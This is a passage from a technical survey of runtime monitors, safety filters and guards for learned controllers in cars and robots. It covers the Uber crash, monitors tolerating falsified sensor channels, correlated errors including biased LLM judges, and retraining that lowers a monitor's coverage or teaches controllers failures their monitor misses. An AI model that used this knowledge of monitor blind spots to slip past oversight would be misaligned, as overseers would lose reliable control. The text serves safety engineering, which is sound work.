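| Time before impact | Sensor | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar | Vehicle |
| 5.2 s | Lidar | Other |
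| 4.2 s | Lidar | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Lidar | Alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 s | Lidar | Bicycle |
| 1.5 s | Lidar | Unknown |
| 1.2 s | Lidar | Bicycle |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and treated her as an object that had just appeared. The NTSB also found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

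The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software was meant to verify the hazard or find a way round it, and the human operator could take over, but she was not watching the road. The car, a Volvo, also had factory-fitted emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

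A rough calculation indicates how much the delay mattered. If the car was travelling at 19 m/s (about 43 mph) and could brake at 6 m/s², it needed 30 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 1.6 seconds before it would have reached her.

| Full braking begins | Distance to pedestrian | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 s before | 49.4 m | Car stops in time |
| 1.2 s before | 22.8 m | 9.3 m/s |
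| 0.2 s before | 3.8 m | 17.8 m/s |

Without the delay, the car would still have hit her, but at about half the speed. To avoid the collision, the software would have had to recognise the danger earlier, which required a stable prediction of her path.

A guard that tracked every object without classifying it might have done this, because lidar detected her for more than five seconds. But it would have had to predict that she was about to enter the car's lane. The NTSB timeline first places her partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before impact, so a guard that monitored only the lane ahead would probably have braked slightly too late.

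The delay and the local model affected the whole system, so a second check on the planned path would have had both problems too. Bloomfield and Rushby call Uber's way of combining sensors particularly poor. Developers now use better methods, but nobody knows how to assure those either.

### How many false measurements a monitor can tolerate

A monitor that builds its own local model still needs correct measurements. Al-Eryani works out how many measurement channels can be false before a monitor fails.

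If two sensors measure the distance to an obstacle and one reads 20 metres while the other reads 40, the monitor cannot tell which is right. With three sensors and at most one fault, it can trust the two that agree. In general, the monitor needs at least 2q + 1 sensors to tolerate q faulty ones, because with fewer, the faulty sensors could equal or outnumber the working ones.

Al-Eryani's condition extends this to systems with many state variables. The system must be 2q-sparse observable, meaning that engineers can remove any 2q channels and still work out the complete state from the rest over time. If measurements are noise-free, a monitor that lets the controller run until the state leaves the trigger set can guarantee safety against q false channels if and only if this condition holds. The "only if" part assumes that the controller can drive the system into the states that the monitor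 would confuse. The false values can be anything, so the guarantee covers both accidental faults and attacks.

In the simulated mobile network from the earlier example, six channels carry data from phones, which an attacker might influence, and two are counters inside the base stations, which the attacker cannot falsify. The monitor can tolerate only one false channel among these eight.

A monitor can tolerate more false channels if it doesn't need the complete state. One that only has to protect a particular cell can tolerate two, and one that only checks the total load can tolerate three. In tests on 32 networks of different shapes, checking only the total load raised the limit in 78 percent of cases. It made no difference in networks where the cells form a chain.

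Trusted channels can help even more. With a third trusted counter, the counters determine the complete state by themselves, so the monitor can ignore the phone channels, even if all six are false at once. Before adding another camera, engineers could therefore check whether the monitor's most reliable sensors can detect the hazard on their own.

If the condition fails, the monitor can still keep the system safe if it considers every state consistent with its measurements and switches to the fallback when any of them lies outside the trigger set. In one simulated attack, a monitor that relied on a single consistent state, which the attacker could choose, never switched, and the load deviation reached 53 times the safe limit. The monitor that considered all consistent states switched at step 13, and the deviation peaked at 58 percent of the limit. An attacker can still force this monitor to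 switch by making a dangerous state look possible, which reduces availability but keeps the system safe.

Noise also makes more states look possible. To avoid unnecessary switches, the monitor needs

margin ≥ 2 × noise / (trigger level − normal operating level),

where the margin measures how clearly the channels reveal a dangerous deviation after the worst possible removal of 2q channels. In one configuration the margin is 0.913, the trigger level 0.30 and the normal operating level 0.20. The noise can then be at most about 0.046.

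Al-Eryani also tested a monitor that scores learned agents by how well their reports agree. When one agent made an ordinary mistake, its trust score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when false measurements misled all the agents consistently, no score fell below 0.48, even though the network left its safe set. Consistency checks between a controller and its monitor have the same limit if neither has a trusted measurement.

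The numbers come mostly from one small network with simplified linear dynamics, and they can be sensitive to modelling errors. When engineers fit a model to data with an error of about 0.14 percent, the standard calculation gave the number of false channels the monitor could tolerate as three instead of one. The margin hardly changed, so it is the more reliable figure.

### Shared training data and labels

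Two networks with different sensors can still learn the same blind spot from similar training data. If the data contain nobody in a wheelchair, a camera network and a lidar network may both handle wheelchair users badly. Engineers also often start both networks from the same pretrained network, which has already learned general features from a large dataset. If those features don't distinguish a person in a dark coat from a shadow, a small monitor trained on top of them probably won't either. A probe such as SAFE's has the same weakness because it estimates the risk of failure from the controller's own hidden states.

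Shared labels are harder to notice. Training a network requires so many labelled examples that developers often have another AI system label them, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby don't consider the labels high quality. Suppose the labelling system overlooks 1 percent of pedestrians, all of them partly hidden by umbrellas. A controller and a monitor trained on those labels both learn to ignore such people. If the same system also labels the test images, both networks can get a perfect score. Someone who checked 300 randomly chosen pedestrians by hand would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing label.

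In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one language model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for other models. Models less accurate than the judge scored better than they should have, because the judge marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. Models from the judge's own company often had the most inflated scores.

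A judge that uses its own knowledge instead of a fixed answer key has a similar bias. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the free-text answers of other models. The judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 percent from a Llama model, although the Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 41 percent to the Llama model's 51. Across all judges, models that resembled the judge received higher scores even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

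### Safety filters with a learned world model

Some hazards, such as a robot spilling a drink, are hard to describe by distances and speeds. Newer safety filters handle these with a learned world model. One network compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and another predicts how an action will change that state. Engineers label examples of failures, and the filter learns which latent states make failure unavoidable. Like other filters, it then blocks actions that would take the robot out of the recoverable set, but here both the set and the local model are learned.

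The world model can be wrong about actions that are rare in its training data. It may predict that a fast movement will leave the cup upright because its training data has no example of such a movement ending in a spill. A controller trained inside the same world model that the filter uses is especially dangerous, because it will tend to find actions that the model wrongly rates as good, and the filter will approve them based on the same errors.

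Filters can reduce this risk by estimating their own uncertainty from disagreement between several prediction networks, as some output monitors do. Suppose five networks predict a safety margin, where anything below zero means a spill, and the filter allows an action only if the average minus two standard deviations is positive. If the average is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the result is 0.20 and the filter allows the action. If the standard deviation is 0.40 instead, the result is −0.50 and the filter blocks it. Conformal prediction can help set the threshold, but the limits described earlier for unfamiliar conditions still apply.

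This method detects only uncertainty that the networks don't share. If the first network compresses a full glass and an empty one into the same latent state, all five predictions start from the same wrong information. They may agree closely on a margin of 0.30, and the filter will then let the robot tip the full glass. Training more prediction networks would not help, because the latent state no longer shows whether the glass is full. The filter would need a better first network or another measurement, such as the weight of the glass.

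### Shared assumptions about where the machine operates

Engineers also usually define the conditions a machine has to handle, called its operational design domain, once for the whole system. The controller, the monitor and the tests therefore all start from the same list of hazards. If that list leaves out pedestrians who cross between junctions, nobody may think to train the controller on them, program a monitor to detect them or test either component with them. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a person thrown under the wheels, as happened in the Cruise crash. They add that such cases don't seem to become much rarer as developers collect more of them.

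Separate hazard lists for the controller and monitor would help, especially if the monitor's developers did not start from the controller's list. Developers could also divide the operating domain into what Bloomfield and Rushby call micro-ODDs, each with its own, simpler guard. One guard might use radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, while another checks the road further ahead and controls the car's speed on motorways. But a detector has to choose between them, and if it misclassifies a motorway as a city street, the car has the wrong guard at high speed. If the controller also uses the detector's output, the controller and guard may fail together.

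### Measured agreement in error

Two accurate networks agree most of the time because both are right, so agreement alone is weak evidence that they share errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) therefore measures error consistency as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here, two networks agree on an input when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, two networks with 90 percent accuracy would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of inputs. If they actually agree on 91 percent, κ is 0.5, where zero means the level of agreement expected by chance.

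If a controller and a monitor have the same error rate p, then

P(monitor wrong, given that the controller is wrong) = p + κ(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, the monitor is wrong in 55 percent of the cases where the controller is wrong, compared with 10 percent if their errors were independent.

For vision networks, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found an average κ of 0.23 between networks, about the same as the 0.22 between monkeys in the same dataset. It attributes the much higher values in earlier work to bias in the step that converts a network's activity into a choice. Even with a κ of 0.23, if a controller and its monitor each had an error rate of 1 percent, the monitor would miss about 24 percent of the controller's errors.

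People and vision networks also share some errors. *LAION-C* (2025) tested both on images that differ from ordinary training data and measured an overlap in their errors of between 0.15 and 0.45. It concludes that people and networks still behave quite differently. Even so, the shared errors mean that a person who checks a network's camera images is not fully independent of it.

Two language models can both be wrong but choose different answers, so researchers also measure how often they choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models on two large sets of multiple-choice results.

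| Source of results | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23 percent, the level expected by chance, to 100 percent. Some of these questions may have mistakes in the answer key.

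Tieman and Markou (2026) use a stricter baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair of models, they use the other 36 models in the study to estimate how tempting the wrong answers are. Average agreement in error was above this baseline even among the most diverse pairs.

More capable models also tend to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this trend among 130 models, although they compared each model only with models from other developers. Their measure also takes into account the probability each model gives to each answer. The cause is unclear, but as two models improve, each may become less useful for catching the other's remaining errors. All these language-model results come from test questions, so they are only indirect evidence about robots and cars.

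### What diversity gains and what disagreement costs

Choosing models from different sources helps somewhat. In the HuggingFace data, Kim and colleagues estimate that sharing a company adds 6.6 percentage points to agreement in error and sharing a basic architecture adds 7.6. If these effects are causal, choosing two models of average accuracy that share neither rather than both would lower agreement from about 54 to 40 percent, removing about a third of the excess over random choice. In the Helm data, sharing a company adds only 2.2 points.

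It may work better to choose models by how differently they behave. Tieman and Markou compare models by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. If two texts share patterns, a compression program needs less space to store them together. The distance between texts x and y is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C is the compressed size and xy is one text followed by the other. If the texts take up 100 and 120 bytes separately and 180 together, the distance is 0.67. The researchers then remove the part of the distance that comes merely from how often each character occurs, which they estimate by shuffling the texts.

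On ten unrelated tests, the corrected agreement in error was 0.167 among the least diverse pairs of models and 0.086 among the most diverse, on a scale where zero is chance. It barely changed with differences in meaning between the answers (0.141 and 0.139). After the researchers controlled for accuracy and meaning, the correlation between diversity and shared errors was modest, at −0.216. They did not test whether choosing diverse models makes a combined system more reliable.

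A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions and reached 84.3 percent accuracy, while the best model reached 90.5 percent alone. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer. A monitor, however, only has to detect that something may be wrong, not find the right answer, so it could raise an alarm whenever the models disagree.

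Disagreement also causes false alarms. Suppose a controller and a monitor each judge whether the road is clear, and each is wrong in 1 percent of cases. The results for 10,000 cases depend on κ as follows.

| κ | Both wrong, no alarm | Only the controller wrong | Only the monitor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 0.23 | 24 | 76 | 76 |
| 0.45 | 46 | 54 | 54 |

Making the components more diverse reduces missed errors but increases false alarms. Two components with the same blind spots will rarely disagree, so a low rate of disagreement is not good evidence of safety.

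The best argument for using different sensors is that the same physical conditions are less likely to blind both. Darkness, for example, is unlikely to blind a camera and a lidar at once, because a lidar doesn't need daylight. Bloomfield and Rushby expect separate sensors or perception software to improve safety, but warn that it is difficult to manage two local models without false alarms. They also suggest giving the monitor a simpler object model that detects objects without classifying them and surrounds each with a safety margin. This would have avoided the changing classifications in the Uber crash, but the monitor would also brake for an empty cardboard box that the controller had correctly decided to drive over. A simpler model is plausibly more trustworthy, but this is hard to prove.

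Engineers could instead combine different perception systems into one local model that predicts what each sensor should detect next. If a car ahead disappears from the camera image, the software would look for an explanation, such as a white truck blocking the view that is hard to see against the clouds. Bloomfield and Rushby find this attractive because each wrong prediction is a sign that the local model may be wrong. However, the controller and the guard would again share one local model, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider the available assurance for it modest.

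Waiting for repeated alarms reduces false alarms but delays the response. The golf cart's distance measurements varied so much between images that it sometimes braked for an object at a safe distance, and a single brake signal made it stop completely. Bloomfield and colleagues propose braking only after several brake signals in a row. At ten signals per second, requiring three would delay braking by 0.2 seconds, compared with Uber's one second. A short wait can filter out random measurement errors but not a persistent false alarm, such as the one for the cardboard box.

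## What retraining the controller does to its monitor

The controller's mistakes determine which hazards a monitor has to deal with, even when the monitor has its own sensors, training data and labels. Retraining the controller changes those mistakes, so it can change the monitor's coverage even if the monitor itself stays the same.

### An average over one controller's hazards

Suppose a monitor averts 90 percent of hazards on straight roads and 40 percent at junctions. Engineers retrain the controller, and the number of hazards per 1,000 hours of driving changes as follows.

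| Controller | Hazards on straight roads | Hazards at junctions | Accidents with monitor | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80% |
| After retraining | 20 | 30 | 20 | 60% |

The new controller creates half as many hazards, but the car has as many accidents as before. Engineers who assumed that coverage was still 80 percent would expect only 10 accidents.

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, give the general formula. Let Q(x) be the probability that situation x occurs, L(x, y) the probability that the controller responds to it with output y, and θ(x) the probability that the response is a failure. Let m(x, y) be 1 if y is a failure that the monitor misses, and 0 otherwise. Then

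coverage = 1 − Σ m(x, y) L(x, y) Q(x) / Σ θ(x) Q(x).

L and θ describe the controller, so a monitor's coverage is defined only for a particular controller. Changing the controller can in principle move coverage anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. For example, a monitor for a program that calculates sines might reject any result above 1. It would detect every failure if the program's wrong results were all 1.2, but none if they were all 0.3.

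Engineers who test the monitor separately in each kind of situation have to weight the results by how many of the controller's hazards arise there, not by how often the situation occurs. If the example car spends half its time at junctions, weighting by time gives a coverage of 65 percent, which is too low for the old controller and too high for the new one. Popov and Strigini express this error as a covariance between the controller's failure probability and the monitor's coverage, and point out that nobody knows its sign in advance.

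Engineers often estimate a monitor's coverage by fault injection, adding artificial faults and counting how many it detects. Popov and Strigini consider this sound for computer faults caused by cosmic rays, because a stronger beam in the laboratory produces the same mix of faults, only more often. They see no such reason to trust it for design faults. Testing with artificial driving hazards has the same weakness, since the next version of the controller may create a different mix of hazards.

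Improving a controller can make the whole system worse unless the new version succeeds wherever the old one did. Retraining a neural network adjusts many of its parameters at once, with no guarantee that the network will still succeed in all those cases.

### The driving experiment

Terrosi and colleagues measured the effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They saved the camera-based driving network at five stages of training and tested each version with the same lidar monitor, which contained no machine learning.

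The tests covered 150 trips through a simulated town. Each trip took place in four traffic conditions, with four random variations of each condition, which makes 2,400 scenarios. The default condition had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The researchers first let each network drive without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination, and recorded the network's commands. They then replayed every run with the monitor and enabled its emergency braking only for the last two seconds before the crash. If the monitor had been able to brake throughout, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and kept it from reaching the hazard.

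| Training stage | Default: crashes per km, network alone | Default: coverage | Default: crashes per km with monitor | Vehicles doubled: crashes per km, network alone | Vehicles doubled: coverage | Vehicles doubled: crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
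| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In default traffic, the network alone crashed 42 percent less often at stage 5 than at stage 2, but the network and monitor together crashed about as often as before. At stage 2 the monitor averted 0.38 crashes per km and failed to avert 0.12. At stage 5 it averted about 0.17 and failed to avert about 0.12. So the additional training mostly removed crashes the monitor would have averted anyway.

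With twice as many vehicles, the stage 5 network crashed 26 percent less often than the stage 2 network when it drove alone, but 18 percent more often with the monitor. Averaged over the four traffic conditions, the car with the stage 5 network crashed 0.174 times per km. Engineers who assumed that the coverage measured at stage 2 still applied would have predicted 0.107, which is 39 percent too low.

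The monitor still helped at every stage, and the car was safer at stage 5 than at stage 1 in every traffic condition.

The 18 percent increase is less certain than the fall in coverage. Each traffic condition had 600 trips, and each trip could end in at most one crash, so the increase is based on at most about 150 crashes that the monitor failed to avert at stage 2 and 240 at stage 5. Chance could plausibly produce an 18 percent increase with numbers this small. But coverage fell by 14 to 19 percentage points between these stages in all four conditions, and that is hard to attribute to chance in the tests.

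All five networks came from a single training run, and a second run might, by chance, have left a different mix of hazards. The networks were also poor drivers: even at stage 5, the network alone crashed about once every 3.4 km in default traffic. A network that drives well enough for public roads may have quite different weaknesses.

The replay method also excluded crashes caused by the monitor. With twice as many vehicles, the monitor raised false alarms in 0.8 percent of simulation steps at stage 5, or about once every 12 seconds on average. Braking at each one would have caused trouble in real traffic. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that retraining could add to this problem, because a better controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that trigger emergency braking.

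The paper presents the experiment as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. It argues that engineers must test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller.

### A robot arm with fewer but less visible failures

No direct replication of the driving experiment seems to exist, but *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fall in coverage for a simulated robot arm that has to place a cube in a tray. The monitor is a vision-language model that judges from a single final image whether the attempt succeeded. The researchers trained the controller only on attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes, so the monitor's verdicts did not influence training. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random starting values.

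They concentrated on attempts that ended with the arm still holding the cube above the tray floor.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended with the cube still held | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of these failures that the monitor missed | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Missed failures as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The monitor misses some failures because the camera looks at the tray from the front at a low angle, so the rim hides the gap under a cube that the arm holds just above the floor. In a separate test, the monitor missed 148 of 160 such failures when the cube was below the rim and none of 160 when it was above. Retraining the controller raised the share of failures with the cube below the rim from 31 to 53 percent.

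The miss rate of the robot arm's monitor rose by a factor of about 1.6. It rose by the same factor, from 25 to 40 percent, in the driving experiment with twice as many vehicles. The robot arm still became safer overall because its failures fell to about a ninth of their earlier number, whereas the car's crashes without the monitor fell only to about three quarters of theirs. Retraining makes the whole system less safe if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the number of hazards falls.

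Guan and colleagues warn that their controller may exaggerate the effect. The controller is a fixed script with a few adjustable settings, and it uses the same height setting whether or not it releases the cube. When it learns to release cubes from a lower height, it therefore also lowers the cubes it fails to release. When the researchers refitted these settings to all attempts instead of only the successful ones, the miss rate already rose to 41 percent. A neural network might not link the two heights. The main result also comes from only one combination of monitor, task and camera.

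A better controller also makes coverage harder to measure because it produces fewer of these failures. At the rates in this experiment, engineers would need about 630 attempts with the untrained controller to observe 100 of them, and about 5,700 with the trained one.

### Why some guarantees survive retraining

Wan and colleagues prove that a guard's risk bound can hold for every controller. Popov and Strigini's formula shows how this is consistent with the measurements. If the monitor misses nothing, m(x, y) is zero for every situation and every response, and coverage is 100 percent whichever controller supplies the weights. Retraining can change coverage only if the monitor handles some hazards worse than others. The lidar monitor is far from perfect, since it failed to avert between 24 and 46 percent of crashes.

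Even with a good model of the machine, a guard may work better for some controllers than for others. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that looks ahead with an exact simulator, in eight pairings of a robot policy with a set of tasks. The filter made the robot safer in all eight, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. Unsafe attempts fell by about four fifths in one pairing, from 29.5 to 6.0 percent, and by about two fifths in another, from 59.6 to 36.6 percent. The tasks differed as well as the policies, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the policy.

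A guard that does work for any controller can still fail after a change to the machine. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, simulated a vehicle that had to reach a goal between ten obstacles. Its shield kept the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance,

mv² / (2F),

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. The researchers then varied the mass and the braking force. Reducing the force from 2 to 0.5, for instance, makes the braking distance four times as long. With the old values still in the shield, the vehicle collided mainly when it was heavy or its brakes were weak.

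Updating the shield eliminated the collisions in every configuration for all five learned controllers, without retraining them. Retraining them afterwards had little effect on performance in most cases. This is what we would expect from a guarantee that holds for any controller, but the conditions were ideal because the simulation had no noise and the shield had the vehicle's exact position and speed.

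### Training with the guard switched on

A guard that is active during training also affects what the controller learns, because its corrections can keep the reward from reflecting how bad a proposal was. Suppose the barrier filter for the braking car requires braking at 1 m/s² or harder. It changes a proposal to hold speed and a proposal to accelerate at 3 m/s² into the same braking at 1 m/s², so both earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the correction, which would be four times as large for the second proposal. The paper cites earlier work in which a proportional penalty often led to better performance than a constant penalty or none.

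A controller may therefore come to rely on its guard. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers with four types of guard or none, using ten random starting values for each setup, and tested them with the guard on and off. They concluded that training with a guard always carries a risk of dependence. They also found that many published advantages of safe training methods almost disappeared under fair comparison, for example when the ordinary controllers no longer had to learn to keep driving after a crash.

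*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that a controller's dependence on its guard does no harm as long as the guard stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained behind a filter and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the controller learns to avoid unnecessary overrides by that filter. Replacing the guard can therefore disrupt how the two work together, just as retraining the controller can, although updating the shield caused few problems in Stolz and colleagues' simple task.

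Controllers may also learn to use the leeway that a guard gives them. *Learning When to Act* (2026) studies controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Controllers trained with a guard and a penalty for its interventions waited on average 1.27 to 1.84 times as long as those trained with neither. Longer waits reduce communication but give errors more time to grow.

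The evidence on gaps in the guard is more worrying. *ShieldNN* (2020) describes a filter that kept a simulated car away from obstacles. Cars trained with the filter hit the kerb more often, in both training and testing, than cars trained without it. The filter did not cover kerbs, so some of the danger had moved outside its protection.

The risk grows if the monitor decides which attempts the controller learns from. Guan and colleagues trained controllers on the attempts that a smaller vision-language model had accepted. With one camera view, this model often accepted attempts that left the cube on the table behind the tray. After training, the cube ended up there in 15.4 percent of attempts. When the researchers kept the number of wrong verdicts the same but assigned them to attempts at random, the figure was 1.2 percent. The controller had learned a particular failure from the consistent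 errors, whereas random errors largely cancelled out. The effect was clear in only about half of the eight combinations of monitor, task and camera. In a related experiment, checking each accepted attempt from a second camera angle raised the final success rate in the setting described above from about 76 to 94 percent.

Engineers can also train the controller on the guard's interventions. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) generates new training data from them, and Neural Simplex retrains its network while the fallback is in control. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on a monitor's alerts would reduce its coverage further. It probably would, because the alerts come only from hazards that the monitor detects. If such training had removed every crash that the monitor averted at stage 2 in default traffic, and changed nothing else, coverage would have fallen from 76 percent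 to zero. The car would have needed fewer emergency stops but would still have crashed 0.12 times per km. To prevent those crashes, engineers would have to train on hazards that the monitor misses, which they can find only by other means.

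## Combining the layers and arguing that the system is safe

A system can use both a simple guard that engineers can verify and a learned guard that detects more hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures by how strong a safety claim each supports.

### From no guard to several

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the primary controller into learned perception software, which builds the local model, and an action part, which uses that model to choose commands. Two types of guard can override the commands. An action guard checks them against safety rules, using a local model built by learned perception. A backup guard is conventional software with its own simple model of the surroundings, such as a system that uses radar to trigger emergency braking.

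| Architecture | Source of the guards' information | Safety claim for the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No guard | None | None that engineers can assure |
| 2. Backup guard | Its own conventional sensing | Strong, for hazards that the backup can detect and avert |
| 3. Action guard | The controller's local model | None that engineers can assure |
| 4. Action guard and backup guard | The controller's local model, and the backup's own sensing | As in 2, with fewer emergency interventions |
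| 5. Action guard with separate perception | A second local model | None that engineers can assure |
| 6. Action guard with pooled perception | One local model, shared with the controller, that combines different perception systems | Weak |
| 7. Pooled perception and backup guard | The pooled local model, and the backup's own sensing | As in 2, with some assurance that emergency interventions will be rare |
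| 8. Pooled perception and several backup guards | As in 7, plus a detector that recognises the driving conditions | As in 7, with interventions that suit the conditions |

They loosely associate strong assurance with failure rates of about 10⁻⁹, modest assurance with 10⁻⁶ and weak assurance with 10⁻³.

A car with architecture 5 may be safer than a car without a guard, because a second perception system could well detect a pedestrian that the first one missed. Architecture 5 still gets a poor verdict because the ranking is based on what engineers can demonstrate. The action guard will approve a harmful command if its own local model is wrong, and nobody can show how rarely that happens. Pooling the perception systems instead lets the software compare them, which Bloomfield and Rushby accept as grounds for a weak claim.

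### Guards with and without machine learning

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if it has a guard that uses no machine learning for perception or action and that engineers can assure by conventional methods. If all the guards depend on machine learning, usually for perception, the system is "unassuredly guarded".

A guard can reliably keep a drone inside a geofence, a boundary defined by coordinates. Suppose the drone has a top speed of 20 m/s and the guard can slow it by 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop. If the guard takes up to half a second to react and the measured position can be wrong by 5 metres, the guard has to intervene 55 metres before the boundary. Engineers can check each of these numbers on a test field, and none of them depends on how the neural network chooses its commands. However, engineers can claim only that the drone will stay inside the boundary,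 so somebody else has to keep people and other aircraft out.

A car in city traffic has no comparable boundary. Its action guard depends on learned perception to locate other road users, identify the road layout and interpret signs and signals. A conventional backup would make the car assuredly guarded too, but only against the hazards it can handle.

Developers can sometimes change the task so that a conventional guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on an isolated track instead of among pedestrians and cars. Many robots could similarly work inside a "virtual cage".

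A conventional component can also depend on a learned one. Aslam and colleagues plan a fallback perception system for their car that uses no machine learning. It clusters lidar points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. But the car switches to this system only when the Anomaly Monitor, which consists of neural networks, raises an alarm. If the monitor misses an unfamiliar object, the conventional software never takes over. A stronger safety claim would require the conventional software to run all the time and be able to brake by itself.

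### The nuclear model

Nuclear power stations usually have three layers. The control system runs the plant efficiently and safely. If the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, a limitation system intervenes but keeps it running. If the plant leaves that range, a shutdown system stops the reactor.

Only the shutdown system has to meet the strict safety target. Engineers build the other two carefully but do not rely on them for the safety claim. The limitation system is still useful because it almost certainly makes emergency shutdowns rarer, and these are disruptive and expensive.

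In a car, the corresponding layers would be the primary controller, a second learned system concerned only with safety, and a conventional emergency brake. Suppose the controller gets into a situation that triggers the emergency brake once every 100 hours, and one emergency stop in 1,000 causes a rear-end collision. The car would then have one such collision every 100,000 hours. If the middle layer resolves 90 percent of these situations more gently, the car makes an emergency stop only once every 1,000 hours, and the collision rate falls to one every million hours.

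Engineers can show this benefit with modest evidence. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day would make about one emergency stop a day, so the operator could count them. The argument that the brake prevents serious accidents does not need to rely on the middle layer. However, engineers should not assume that the brake works as well on the remaining 10 percent of situations as on the original mix, because those situations may be harder.

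In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of the cardboard box, the controller would drive over the box and the emergency brake would stop for it, but the middle layer can change lanes in good time. The middle layer could also reject the fastest route to a destination because the road may be icy.

Developers have to design the layers as a whole, because a manoeuvre may be safe but still trigger the emergency brake. The controller then has to choose another one, even if it is slower. The layers also have to be different enough that they don't make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby call these requirements challenging.

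### Guards for narrow operating conditions

Backup guards can be less crude if each covers only one micro-ODD, such as dense traffic or motorways. In dense traffic, a short-range radar may be enough, because a car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 10 m/s stops in 8.3 metres. On a motorway, slowing gently from 30 to 25 m/s at 1 m/s² takes 137.5 metres, so the guard needs a longer-range sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest cameras with conventional image processing for this.

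The detector that selects the guard needs about as much assurance as the guards. Suppose the right guard fails to avert one hazard in 10,000, but the detector selects the wrong guard in one case in 100. If the wrong guard never helps, the car is unprotected against about one hazard in 100, and better guards would barely reduce that rate.

Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task is rather simple and may not require machine learning. A digital map and the car's position might be enough to identify a motorway, although maps can contain errors. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian had a mislabelled lane edge in its map. Roadworks or a traffic jam can also make a motorway resemble a different operating condition. When the detector is unsure, the car could slow to a speed at which the dense-traffic guard can stop it in time.

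### Building the assurance case

An assurance case for a guarded system starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote an assurance case template for systems with a monitor, on behalf of the UK defence laboratory Dstl. Their example is a learned sensor, such as a camera with an object-recognition network.

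Before using the template, engineers must establish that a monitor is feasible. There must be an operating envelope, a set of conditions and behaviours, that is safe but leaves the system enough freedom to be useful. Engineers must also be able to assure this envelope more easily than the network. The monitor must then detect a departure from the envelope early enough for a recovery action to help.

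The case then makes three main claims:

- The sensor performs as required.
- The guards detect when the system may be leaving its envelope.
- The recovery actions bring it back or make it safe.

The template's fourth claim, called a side claim, is that these three together are enough. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this the important one, because each component can meet its own specification while the combination fails. In Uber's system, for example, the delay meant to prevent false alarms used up most of the time left to brake.

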